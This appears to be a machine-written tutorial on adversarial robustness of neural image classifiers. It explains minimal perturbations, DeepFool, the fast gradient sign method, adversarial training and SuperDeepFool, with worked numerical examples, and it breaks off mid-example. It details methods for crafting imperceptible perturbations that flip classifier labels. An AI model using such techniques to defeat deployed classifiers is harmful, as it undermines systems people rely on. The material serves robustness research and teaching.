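# Similar Training Examples and Minimal Perturbations as Explanations of Neural Network Robustness: DeepFool and Related Methods

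## Decision boundaries and two ways to explain a decision

A neural network classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its robustness at an input is the size of the smallest change to that input that alters the assigned class. Researchers have known since 2013 that image classifiers with excellent accuracy on new pictures can switch class after a change too small for a person to notice. Finding the smallest such change measures robustness and also gives a sort of explanation, since it shows what the decision depended on near that input. DeepFool, an algorithm from 2015, searches for this change. An older style of explanation shows training cases that resemble the input or that strongly influenced the decision.

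### Scores, regions and distances

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of n numbers such as the pixel intensities of an image, and returns one number for each class. The number fₖ(x) is the score, or logit, of class k, and the predicted label is the class with the highest logit: k̂(x) = argmaxₖ fₖ(x). The inputs that receive the same label make up a decision region. Regions meet at the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal.

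Suppose a toy classifier labels tumours malignant or benign from two measurements, x₁ and x₂, so each tumour is a point on a plane. The malignant logit is 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the benign logit is a constant 35. The decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 35, where the two logits are equal. It crosses the vertical axis at 8.75 and the horizontal axis at about 11.7. The malignant region lies above and to the right of this line, and the benign region lies on the other side. A tumour at (10, 10) has a malignant logit of 70, so it falls in the malignant region. A deep network's boundary usually bends and lies in a space of thousands of dimensions, but it separates regions in the same way.

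The score gap of 35 does not tell us how far the tumour is from the line. Multiply both scores by ten and the gap becomes 350, while the line stays where it was. Distance has to refer to the input, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the robustness of a classifier at x accordingly:

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ such that k̂(x + r) ≠ k̂(x)

Here r is a perturbation, a list of changes to add to x, and ‖r‖ is its size. The r that achieves the minimum is the minimal perturbation, and Δ(x) is the boundary distance, which other authors call the margin. The scores tie on the boundary itself, so the label changes just beyond it. To describe a whole classifier with one number, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide Δ(x) by the length of x and average the result over inputs. The definition of Δ(x) doesn't use the correct label, so a misclassified input has a boundary distance too.

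The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. The perturbation r = (−4.2, −5.6) moves the tumour from (10, 10) to (5.8, 4.4), a point on the line. Its ℓ2 size is √(4.2² + 5.6²) = 7, the smallest of any perturbation that reaches the line, and its ℓ∞ size is 5.6. The perturbation (−5, −5) reaches the line at (5, 5). Its ℓ2 size is larger, about 7.07, but its ℓ∞ size is 5, the smallest possible in that norm. The distance to the boundary is therefore 7 in the ℓ2 norm and 5 in the ℓ∞ norm, and the nearest boundary point also differs.

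The two norms differ much more for images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, uses 3,072 numbers per picture. Shifting each number by 8/255 of the full range gives a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 0.03 and ℓ2 size 1.74. Robustness tests on CIFAR-10 commonly allow either an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 or an ℓ2 change of 0.5, and one can infer rather little about a network's results on one test from its results on the other.

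### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered how close inputs can be to a decision boundary, and introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered to cross it. They picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that would produce it while keeping every pixel within its legal range. An exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimiser. For every network and image they tried, they found a misclassified copy that was hard to tell from the original by eye. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, distortions of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, but accuracy stayed at 51%. The direction of a perturbation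 evidently matters much more than its size. Other networks, trained with different settings or on a separate half of the data, also misclassified many of the altered images, so these examples are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) blamed mainly the linear behaviour of deep networks, whereas early guesses had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and each input moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. For the tumour, that is 5 × 3.5 × 2 = 35, exactly the gap to the boundary. The perturbation's ℓ∞ size stays at ε as n grows, but its effect increases with n, which is very large for an image. The paper's fast gradient sign method applies this to a network by treating it as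 linear around x. It adds η = ε sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss that training minimises and the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which J rises fastest. At ε = 0.25, a network for MNIST misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. The success of such a crude step is decent evidence that networks behave roughly linearly over short distances. The method does not measure Δ(x), because it fixes the size of the perturbation beforehand and then checks whether the label has changed.

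Adversarial training is the obvious countermeasure: generate such inputs during training and teach the network their correct labels. Szegedy's group had tried it on a small scale. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half of the training cost to ordinary digits and half to perturbed ones, which they kept regenerating against the current state of the network. Error on fast-gradient examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network still made its remaining mistakes with an average confidence of 81.4%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then wrote the procedure as a single problem:

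minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over all δ in S

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and S for the set of permitted perturbations, typically all those below some ℓ∞ size. Training alternates between the two halves. For each image, projected gradient descent takes a series of small steps that raise the loss, returning to S whenever a step leaves it; the usual weight update then runs on the perturbed images. The inner search can miss the worst perturbation, so the result is not a proof of robustness. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, the best networks of Mądry and colleagues kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

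CIFAR-10 results have improved since then, but robust models are less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose entries run to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. Part of that difference comes from architecture, but when Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, average accuracy on unaltered images was still 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower across four benchmarks. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the network labels correctly and whose distance to the boundary, Δ(x), exceeds the limit, provided the attack finds a label-changing perturbation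 whenever one exists within the limit. Newer kinds of network have the same problem. *T-VSS* (2026) describes vision-language models, which relate images to text, as highly vulnerable, and lists several attempts to extend adversarial training to them.

### Two questions about one decision

Suppose a doctor asks why the classifier labelled the tumour at (10, 10) malignant. One answer gives the smallest change that would have reversed the label, which is lowering the first measurement by 4.2 and the second by 5.6. Another shows the doctor earlier patients with similar tumours. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses nearly the same example, in which a model classifies a tumour as malignant because, by the model's measure, it is very similar to certain other tumours. Lipton calls both kinds of answer post-hoc explanations, meaning that they give information about a trained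 model without tracing its computation.

Explaining a decision by showing similar earlier cases comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving similar old ones and adapting their solutions. Such a program can justify its output by showing the cases it used. Neural networks have no retrieval step, so in 1999 Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed a way to add one to a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. For a given patient, their method finds the training patients whose records produce the most similar activations in the network's hidden layer. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, point out that the 1999 paper gave no detailed results and no user trials. They also found that a South Korean group had combined networks with case retrieval at about the same time and tested the idea more thoroughly,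 though later reviews mostly credit Caruana.

Explanations made of data points have since multiplied. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, sort them by the relation between the example, the input and the model:

- A similar example is a training case close to the input.
- A counterfactual is the closest case that the model labels differently.
- A semi-factual is the most distant case that still gets the same label.
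- An influential instance is a training case with a large effect on the trained model.
- A prototype is a representative member of a class or of the whole dataset.
- A concept is an element that many examples share, such as the trunk in pictures of trees.

The formula for semi-factuals is looser than the idea behind it. It selects the most distant malignant case, which may lie deep inside the malignant region. Poché and colleagues draw the semi-factual just short of the boundary, where it shows how much the case could change without affecting the label.

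Their formula for counterfactuals connects the doctor's two answers. It gives the point closest to x, within some permitted set, that has a different label. If the permitted set is the training data, that point is a real case, the nearest unlike neighbour. If every possible input is permitted, it is x plus its minimal perturbation. Since the training cases are themselves possible inputs, the boundary can never be farther away than the nearest unlike neighbour, and may be much closer. If the closest benign patient in the toy data is at (4, 3), that patient is 9.2 away from the tumour at (10, 10), while the boundary is 7 away.

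### Three things that "robust" can describe

Boundary distance concerns a prediction under changes to the input. The network stays fixed, and the question is how far x can move.

A prediction can also be robust, or not, to changes in the training set. Here x stays fixed and the network is retrained on different data. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, measure this by the smallest number of training examples, k, whose removal before training would have flipped the prediction. They tested logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on five two-class text problems. In one case the model wrongly labelled a favourable film review as negative, and removing a single training review corrected it. The removed review was hostile and shared little with the misclassified one beyond words such as "sex" and "drugs". The sets were typically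 larger, averaging 151 reviews when the input features were word counts. The search found a set for 78% of the film reviews but only 12% of the student essays. Because the algorithm relies on estimates of each example's effect, a failed search does not show that a prediction is robust, and a successful one gives only an upper limit on k. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, changed labels instead of removing examples and found that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points could always flip a prediction, again for simple two-class models.

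In logistic regression, the predicted probability depends only on which side of the boundary an input lies and how far away it is, so ranking inputs by confidence is the same as ranking them by distance from the boundary in feature space. In experiments on film reviews and essays, Yang and colleagues found that confidence and k tend to rise together, but that many confident predictions had a small k. Those inputs were far from the boundary, but the boundary itself depended on a handful of training examples. Experiments on linear models can't establish whether deep networks behave similarly.

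Finally, the word can apply to an explanation. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small perturbations that change the explanation as much as possible without changing the label. One of their tests used a network that told roses from sunflowers and a method that ranks its 1,000 training images by their influence on a given prediction. They perturbed a test image to reduce the influence of the three top-ranked training images, and they report that such rankings are vulnerable to attack, much like maps of important pixels. A small perturbation can also change the explanation in the toy classifier. Suppose the two malignant patients closest to (10, 10) are at (10, 10.9) and (11, 10). The first is slightly nearer, so it serves as the explanation. If the tumour moves to (10.2, 9.8), the second becomes the nearest, while the score gap goes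 from 35 to 34.8.

Ghorbani and colleagues altered only inputs, but changing the training data can also change an explanation. Deleting the patient at (10, 10.9) removes that patient from any list of similar cases, regardless of the network, so the test is whether the rest of the list stays the same after retraining.

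## DeepFool: finding the smallest perturbation by repeated linear approximation

A short formula gives the minimal perturbation when a decision boundary is straight, but no such formula exists for the curved boundary of a deep network. DeepFool, developed by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as linear near the current point, applies the formula, moves to the resulting point, and repeats until the label changes.

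### One straight boundary

With two classes, the label depends only on f, the first logit minus the second. The classifier chooses the first class where f is positive and the second where f is negative, and the boundary is the set of points where f = 0. In an affine classifier, f is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights.

Adding a perturbation r changes f by w·r, so r reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). Any part of r at right angles to w makes r longer without changing f. The shortest r has no such part, which means it is a multiple of w. Writing r = cw gives c‖w‖² = −f(x), and so

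r = −f(x)w / ‖w‖²

The length of this perturbation is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, which is the boundary distance.

For f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 at the point (3, 4), f = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, w = (3, 4) and ‖w‖² = 25. The formula gives r = −(20/25) × (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. Adding r to the point gives (0.6, 0.8), where f is zero. The same formula gives the tumour's perturbation of (−4.2, −5.6).

At (0.6, 0.8) the two classes have equal scores, so the label hasn't changed yet. Multiplying r by 1.02 moves the point slightly farther, to (0.552, 0.736), where f = −0.4 and the label changes to the second class. DeepFool uses the same factor for deep networks.

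### Several classes

With more than two classes, every other class has a boundary with the current class where their logits are equal. If all the logits are affine, these boundaries are flat, and together they enclose the current decision region, a possibly unbounded polyhedron. Moving x across any one face is enough to change its label.

For each rival class k, let f′ₖ be its logit minus the current class's logit, and let w′ₖ be its weights minus the current class's weights. The two-class formula puts the boundary with class k at a distance of |f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖. Let l be the class for which this distance is smallest. The minimal perturbation is then

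r = |f′ₗ| w′ₗ / ‖w′ₗ‖²

The minus sign is gone because f′ₗ is negative inside the region and r has to raise it to zero. DeepFool doesn't need to check whether another boundary blocks the straight path to the nearest one, because any boundary the path crossed first would be nearer.

Suppose class A has a constant logit of 10, class B has 6 + x₁, and class C has 3x₁ + 4x₂. At (0, 0) the logits are 10, 6 and 0, so the classifier chooses A. The boundary with B is 4/1 = 4 away, but the boundary with C is 10/5 = 2 away, because C's logit can rise five times as fast as B's. The minimal perturbation is (10/25) × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6), which reaches the boundary where the label changes to C. The nearest boundary is therefore not always with the class that has the second-highest logit. In this example, a method that moved the input towards B would estimate the distance as twice its true value.

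### Other norms and restricted perturbations

The same reasoning works for any ℓp norm with p of at least 1. By Hölder's inequality, w·r can't exceed ‖w‖_q ‖r‖_p, where q = p/(p − 1). A perturbation that closes a gap of |f| must therefore have an ℓp size of at least |f| / ‖w‖_q. DeepFool measures the distance to each class with this expression and then takes the step that attains it. In coordinate j, that step is

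rⱼ = |f′ₗ| × |w′ₗ,ⱼ|^(q−1) × sign(w′ₗ,ⱼ) / ‖w′ₗ‖_q^q

For p = 2, this is the formula already given. For the ℓ∞ norm, q is 1, and every coordinate moves by the same amount, |f′ₗ| / ‖w′ₗ‖₁, where ‖w′ₗ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the two-class example at (3, 4), that sum is 7, so each coordinate falls by 20/7, or about 2.86, whereas the ℓ2 perturbation changed one coordinate by 3.2.

Moosavi Dezfooli's doctoral thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (2019), adds a version that restricts the perturbation to a chosen subspace, meaning the set of all combinations of some fixed patterns. It projects each w′ₖ onto the subspace before computing the distances and the step. In one demonstration, the patterns were the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. The subspace had about 1/228 as many dimensions as the image, yet it contained an invisible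 perturbation that changed the network's label from "potflower" to "pineapple". In another test, on 1,000 photographs and a network called ResNet-50, the patterns were waves of a given fineness. Coarse waves could fool the network with much smaller perturbations than fine waves could. This is a problem for defences that try to remove adversarial perturbations by filtering out fine detail.

### The full algorithm

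A deep network's logits aren't affine, but near any point a gradient gives a good affine approximation of each one. The gradient ∇fₖ lists how fast the logit of class k changes with each input, so it takes the place of the weights. DeepFool then runs as follows:

1. Start at x₀ = x and record its label.
2. At the current point xᵢ, compute all the logits and their gradients.
3. For every rival class k, subtract the original class's logit and gradient from those of class k, which gives f′ₖ and w′ₖ.
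4. Choose the class l with the smallest |f′ₖ| / ‖w′ₖ‖.
5. Add rᵢ = |f′ₗ| w′ₗ / ‖w′ₗ‖² to the current point.
6. If the label is still the original one, return to step 2. If it has changed, add up all the steps and multiply the total by 1.02.

The gradients change at every pass, so the polyhedron changes too, and the nearest class may change with it. The user doesn't have to choose a target class or a perturbation size in advance. The only setting in the published algorithm is the overshoot, η = 0.02.

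Step 2 takes the most computation because it needs a separate gradient for each class. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes in the version researchers commonly use. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, saves time by considering only the ten classes with the highest logits, including the current one. It also stops after 50 passes, and it clips pixel values to the legal range, which the original algorithm does not do.

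The scores in step 2 should be logits, not the probabilities that a network computes from them. Both give the same boundary, but the probabilities are almost flat far from it, so their gradients are tiny and dividing by them produces enormous steps. In the affine example with f = 20, the first step on probabilities would be about 49 million long, although the boundary is only 4 away.

### A curved boundary by hand

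Let f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4. The boundary is an ellipse that reaches 2 units to each side of the origin and 1 unit above and below it. Outside the ellipse f is positive. Start outside, at (2, 2), where f = 4 + 16 − 4 = 16. The gradient is (2x₁, 8x₂), which is (4, 16) here, and its squared length is 272. The first step is therefore −(16/272) × (4, 16) = (−0.235, −0.941), and it leads to (1.765, 1.059). Repeating the calculation gives:

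| Steps taken | Point | f | Length of next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 16 | 0.970 |
| 1 | (1.765, 1.059) | 3.60 | 0.392 |
| 2 | (1.614, 0.697) | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| 3 | (1.571, 0.623) | 0.0234 | 0.004 |
| 4 | (1.569, 0.620) | 0.00005 | |

After four steps the point is on the ellipse for practical purposes. The total perturbation is (−0.431, −1.380), with a length of about 1.446.

But f is still positive, and further steps won't change that. Each step r makes the linear approximation of f zero, but for this function the true value at the new point is higher by r₁² + 4r₂², which is always positive. In exact arithmetic the point approaches the ellipse forever without crossing it, so the label never changes and the loop never ends. Multiplying the total perturbation by 1.02 solves the problem by moving the point to (1.561, 0.592), where f is about −0.16. The perturbation's length grows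 to 1.475. A program that tested the enlarged perturbation after every step would stop after the third step.

CleverHans avoids the endless loop by adding 0.00001 to the score gap before computing each step. In this example, this takes the fifth step across the ellipse, and the program then also applies the factor of 1.02. From a starting point inside the ellipse, where f is negative, the surplus instead makes the first step go past the boundary, and DeepFool stops there.

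### Newton's method and the missing guarantee

With one input variable, the DeepFool step is −f divided by the slope of f, which is Newton's method, the standard way to find where a function equals zero. With thousands of input variables, f = 0 is one equation in thousands of unknowns, so its linear approximation has infinitely many solutions at each step. DeepFool uses the one closest to the current point. Numerical analysts call this the normal flow method and studied its convergence long before anyone applied it to neural networks. One can also see it as gradient descent with an adaptive step size.

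DeepFool converges quickly because it is closely related to Newton's method. Close to the solution, each Newton step leaves an error roughly proportional to the square of the previous error, which is why f fell from 0.547 to 0.0234 and then to 0.00005 in the table. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three passes on their networks.

Proofs about Newton's method concern reaching the boundary. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) gives one for two classes. Suppose that a ball of radius ε around x contains a boundary point, that the gradient's length is at least ζ everywhere in the ball, and that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. If ε is less than (ζ/β)², DeepFool converges to a point on the boundary. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the ellipse shows. There, β is 8 and the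 gradient's length drops to about 6 within the ball, so the condition requires a boundary point within roughly 0.56 of (2, 2). The boundary is more than twice that far away, but DeepFool still reached it without trouble.

DeepFool may not reach the boundary point nearest to x, because it minimizes each step from the current point rather than the total distance from x. In the ellipse example, the first step went almost straight down and the later ones bent to the left, but the algorithm never checked whether another direction from (2, 2) would have been shorter. With several classes, DeepFool also moves at each pass toward whichever class is nearest in the linear approximation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy for this reason and do not guarantee that it finds the minimal perturbation. They say that the perturbations are small enough in practice to be good approximations,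 although Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later found that DeepFool typically overestimates the distance.

The length of the perturbation found by a successful run is still an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, because the label has changed at the final point.

### The two earlier methods

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the two best-known attacks of the time. Szegedy and colleagues had searched for minimal perturbations by minimising c times the size of the perturbation plus the network's loss for a chosen wrong label, where c is a constant. A large c keeps the perturbation small but may leave the label unchanged, so the method has to repeat the minimisation with different values of c. It would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), but a neural network's loss isn't convex.

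The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of fixed size ε. For logistic regression, whose score is affine, that step is the most damaging perturbation of its ℓ∞ size. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method to a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%, and at ε = 0.25 the error rose to 99%. On such a model, the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool moves in the same direction but also calculates how far to go.

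The step is only approximate on a deep network, but it still made a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 misclassify 87.15% of images at ε = 0.1, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the class that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, predicted for a photograph with ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record.

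### The experiments of 2015 and 2016

The comparison covered six networks: a small LeNet-type convolutional network and a fully connected network for MNIST, another LeNet and a Network in Network (NIN) for CIFAR-10, and pre-trained CaffeNet and GoogLeNet for ImageNet. The fast gradient sign method needs a value of ε, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the smallest one that made a network misclassify 90% of the images.

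| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Penalised optimiser of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 20%, 0.11 s | 100%, 0.02 s | 25%, over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 11%, 0.05 s | 39%, 0.01 s | 12%, over 2 s |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 2.3%, 1.1 s | 12%, 0.18 s | 2.4%, over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 3.0%, 0.22 s | 13%, 0.05 s | 3.9%, over 7 s |
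| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.27%, 0.51 s | 3.5%, 0.05 s | not run |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.19%, 0.80 s | 4.7%, 0.08 s | not run |

The percentages are average ℓ2 perturbation sizes relative to the ℓ2 norm of the image, and the times are per image. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 runs used a 2015 laptop without a graphics card, while the ImageNet runs used a modest graphics card.

DeepFool's main advantage over the penalised optimiser was speed. It was at least 30 times faster on all four networks, and its perturbations were between 4% and 23% smaller. Part of the size difference could arise because Szegedy and colleagues required every pixel to stay within its legal range, and DeepFool doesn't. The speed made it practical to test on ImageNet, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe their results as the first quantitative evaluation of robustness on that dataset. They write that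 a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image is enough to fool a network there, but the averages they report are larger, at about 1/370 of the image's length for CaffeNet and 1/530 for GoogLeNet.

The fast gradient sign perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's on the small datasets, and 13 to 25 times as large on ImageNet. This comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, for two reasons. The fast gradient sign method used a single ε large enough to get nearly all the images misclassified, including those that needed a much smaller change. It is also designed to keep the ℓ∞ size small, while the table measures ℓ2 length. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool and measured both methods in that norm, the fast gradient sign perturbations were about 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's across the four networks tested.

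The table also suggests that accuracy and robustness are separate. GoogLeNet made fewer errors than CaffeNet, yet images lay closer to its decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, NIN made about half as many errors as LeNet but had smaller boundary distances. On MNIST, however, the more accurate network was also more robust. Six networks are too few to show whether more accurate networks are generally more or less robust.

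### Training on the perturbed images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues next tested whether more precise perturbations are better for training. They trained three copies of each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs, or passes through the training set, at half the previous learning rate. They trained one copy only on images perturbed by DeepFool, another only on images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, and the third on the original images again.

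Training on DeepFool's images raised robustness, as measured by DeepFool, by about 50% on MNIST and about 40% for NIN, with much of the change in the first epoch. Training on fast gradient sign images sometimes made a network less robust. DeepFool's images also lowered test error on ordinary images from 1% to 0.8% for LeNet on MNIST and from 11.5% to 11.2% for NIN, while fast gradient sign images raised it to 4.4% and 21.2%, respectively.

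Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the fast gradient sign perturbations were too big. To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by two or three, keeping their direction the same, and trained networks on the results. These networks ended up less robust. A plausible reason is that larger perturbations can make the training labels wrong. A handwritten 1 that the network classifies as a 7 after a minimal perturbation still looks like a 1, but as the perturbation grows, the digit starts to look like a real 7 while still being labelled as a 1.

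This result seems to conflict with Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that training with fast gradient sign images reduced the error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, but the procedures differed. Goodfellow's group trained from the start on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed images, whereas the DeepFool experiments fine-tuned finished networks on perturbed images only. A network no longer trained on ordinary images can easily get worse at them, particularly if the perturbed images are far from anything in the test set. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that oversized perturbations do harm in this kind of fine-tuning.

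Using DeepFool both to make the training images and to score the outcome is also somewhat circular. A network's score could improve because its boundary moved away from the images or because the network became harder for DeepFool to approximate linearly, and the score alone wouldn't show which had happened. Training on minimal perturbations did not become the standard defence. By 2019, Moosavi Dezfooli considered the adversarial training of Mądry's group the most effective method.

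### How a crude attack misjudges a defence

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also fine-tuned NIN on fast gradient sign images again, this time cutting the learning rate by 90%, and measured its robustness over five epochs with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. For the latter, they used the size of the perturbations as the estimate of the distance to the boundary.

DeepFool showed that robustness dropped after the first epoch. The fast gradient sign method did not detect the drop, and it exaggerated the benefit of the training over the following epochs. The network had learned to resist one kind of step, so that step now had to be longer to succeed, but the boundary had moved much less in other directions. Testing the defence only with the attack used to build it would therefore have overestimated its robustness. DeepFool can also overestimate robustness, because its perturbation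 is only an upper limit on the true distance to the boundary, and a defence can increase that limit without increasing the distance.

### DeepFool in 2025 and 2026

DeepFool is still regularly used. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026), which concerns attacks that hide people from detection systems, classes it as a method that estimates robustness from the geometry around an input. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) uses it alongside the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and another optimisation-based attack to evaluate a form of adversarial training. *INSIGHT* (2025) applies it to vision-language models that look for artefacts in AI-generated images. One of these models, InternVL2, often changed its prediction after an almost imperceptible perturbation.

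Some of these tests no longer measure distance directly. *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025), a study of classifiers built partly on quantum hardware, sets a limit ε and shrinks any DeepFool perturbation that exceeds it. A shrunken perturbation usually won't reach the boundary, so the label won't change. The test therefore measures accuracy under perturbations no larger than ε, using DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary instead of the true distance.

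Other researchers use the perturbation itself. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses DeepFool, with the original overshoot of 0.02, to push data points towards the boundary and so distort a measure of how much a model has memorised them. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the perturbation to repair adversarial examples. An adversarial example tends to lie just across the boundary from its original region, so a second attack that pushes it across the nearest boundary may restore its correct label.

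Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rely on DeepFool most heavily, in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*. They put a filter modelled on the electrical connections between retinal cells in front of an image classifier, and compared the filtered network with an undefended network and three other defences. They measured worst-case robustness by the length of DeepFool's perturbations and also counted the iterations. The filtered network had the second-longest perturbations of the five, but DeepFool needed more than ten times as many iterations to find them. They suggest that each image sits at the bottom of a deep well that is hard for an attack to escape.

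Another possible explanation is that the filter hides the gradient. When Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter as a network that gradients could pass through, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent both broke the defence. They think the original filter probably masks the true gradient. DeepFool uses the gradient to choose the direction and length of each step, so if the gradient is misleading, it may search for a long time and return a large perturbation even when the boundary is close.

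## How close the perturbation found is to the smallest one

DeepFool's perturbation changes the label, but a smaller one might too. How much smaller depends on the network. On some image classifiers, later methods have found perturbations about a third as large.

### Upper and lower bounds

Any perturbation that changes the label gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the label. For the tumour at (10, 10), the formula for a straight boundary gives both bounds, because it shows that a perturbation of length 7 reaches the boundary and that no shorter one can.

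With a deep network, an attack can lower the upper bound on the smallest perturbation's size but can't raise the lower bound, and a failed attack changes neither. It may have failed because no perturbation within its limit changes the label, or because it missed one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that high accuracy under attack may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the usual tests can't distinguish them.

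*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used an exact method to find adversarial examples within the permitted perturbation size that projected gradient descent had missed. The attack was far more likely to miss when the smallest adversarial perturbation was only just within the limit. Accuracy under attack therefore overestimates a network's robustness, as does the distance DeepFool measures.

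Accuracy under attack counts the images whose boundary distance exceeds the limit ε, so a full set of distances gives the accuracy at every ε. The standard tests measure it at only one. The choice of ε can change a defence's ranking considerably. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

### Two conditions for a minimum

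Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues check DeepFool against two properties of a minimal perturbation. A minimal perturbation ends on the decision boundary, since otherwise a shorter one in the same direction would also reach it. It also meets the boundary at a right angle, since otherwise sliding its end along the boundary would shorten it. The perturbation is then parallel to the gradient of the score gap, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1.

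To test whether DeepFool stops at the boundary, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shrank its perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 network. A minimal perturbation should no longer change the predicted class once it is shrunk. Most of DeepFool's still changed it until they were down to about 90% of their original length. DeepFool's deliberate 2% overshoot explains only a small part of this, so the last step must often land well inside the neighbouring region.

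The angles were worse. The average cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, but 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, a larger relative of ResNet. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, which would mean the perturbation runs almost parallel to the boundary. However, this test used the gradient at the point where DeepFool stopped, which may differ somewhat from the gradient on the boundary.

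A perturbation can meet both conditions without being the smallest. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, starts from a misclassified image and moves along the boundary towards the original. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), ten runs on the same image ended in two different minima at similar distances. Reaching one minimum therefore doesn't rule out a lower one elsewhere. The right-angle condition also applies only where the boundary is smooth, and the nearest boundary point may lie on a sharp edge where no single perpendicular exists.

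### SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool adds a correction for the angle. It first runs DeepFool until the label changes, at a point x̃. It then computes w, the gradient at x̃ of the new class's logit minus the original class's. It treats the boundary as a flat surface through x̃ at right angles to w, and moves to the point on that surface nearest the original input x₀:

x = x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖²) w

This projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and w. If the new point still has the original label, SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool again from there and repeats the projection. Otherwise it stops. The published version finishes with a line search, which shortens the perturbation until it only just changes the label.

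The ellipse from the previous section shows the effect. Starting at (2, 2), DeepFool reached the ellipse at (1.569, 0.620), after a perturbation of length 1.446. The gradient there is (3.138, 4.960), about 15 degrees away from the direction of the perturbation. Projecting gives the point (1.253, 0.820), which is still outside the ellipse, and two more DeepFool steps lead back to it. Leaving out the factor of 1.02, three rounds give:

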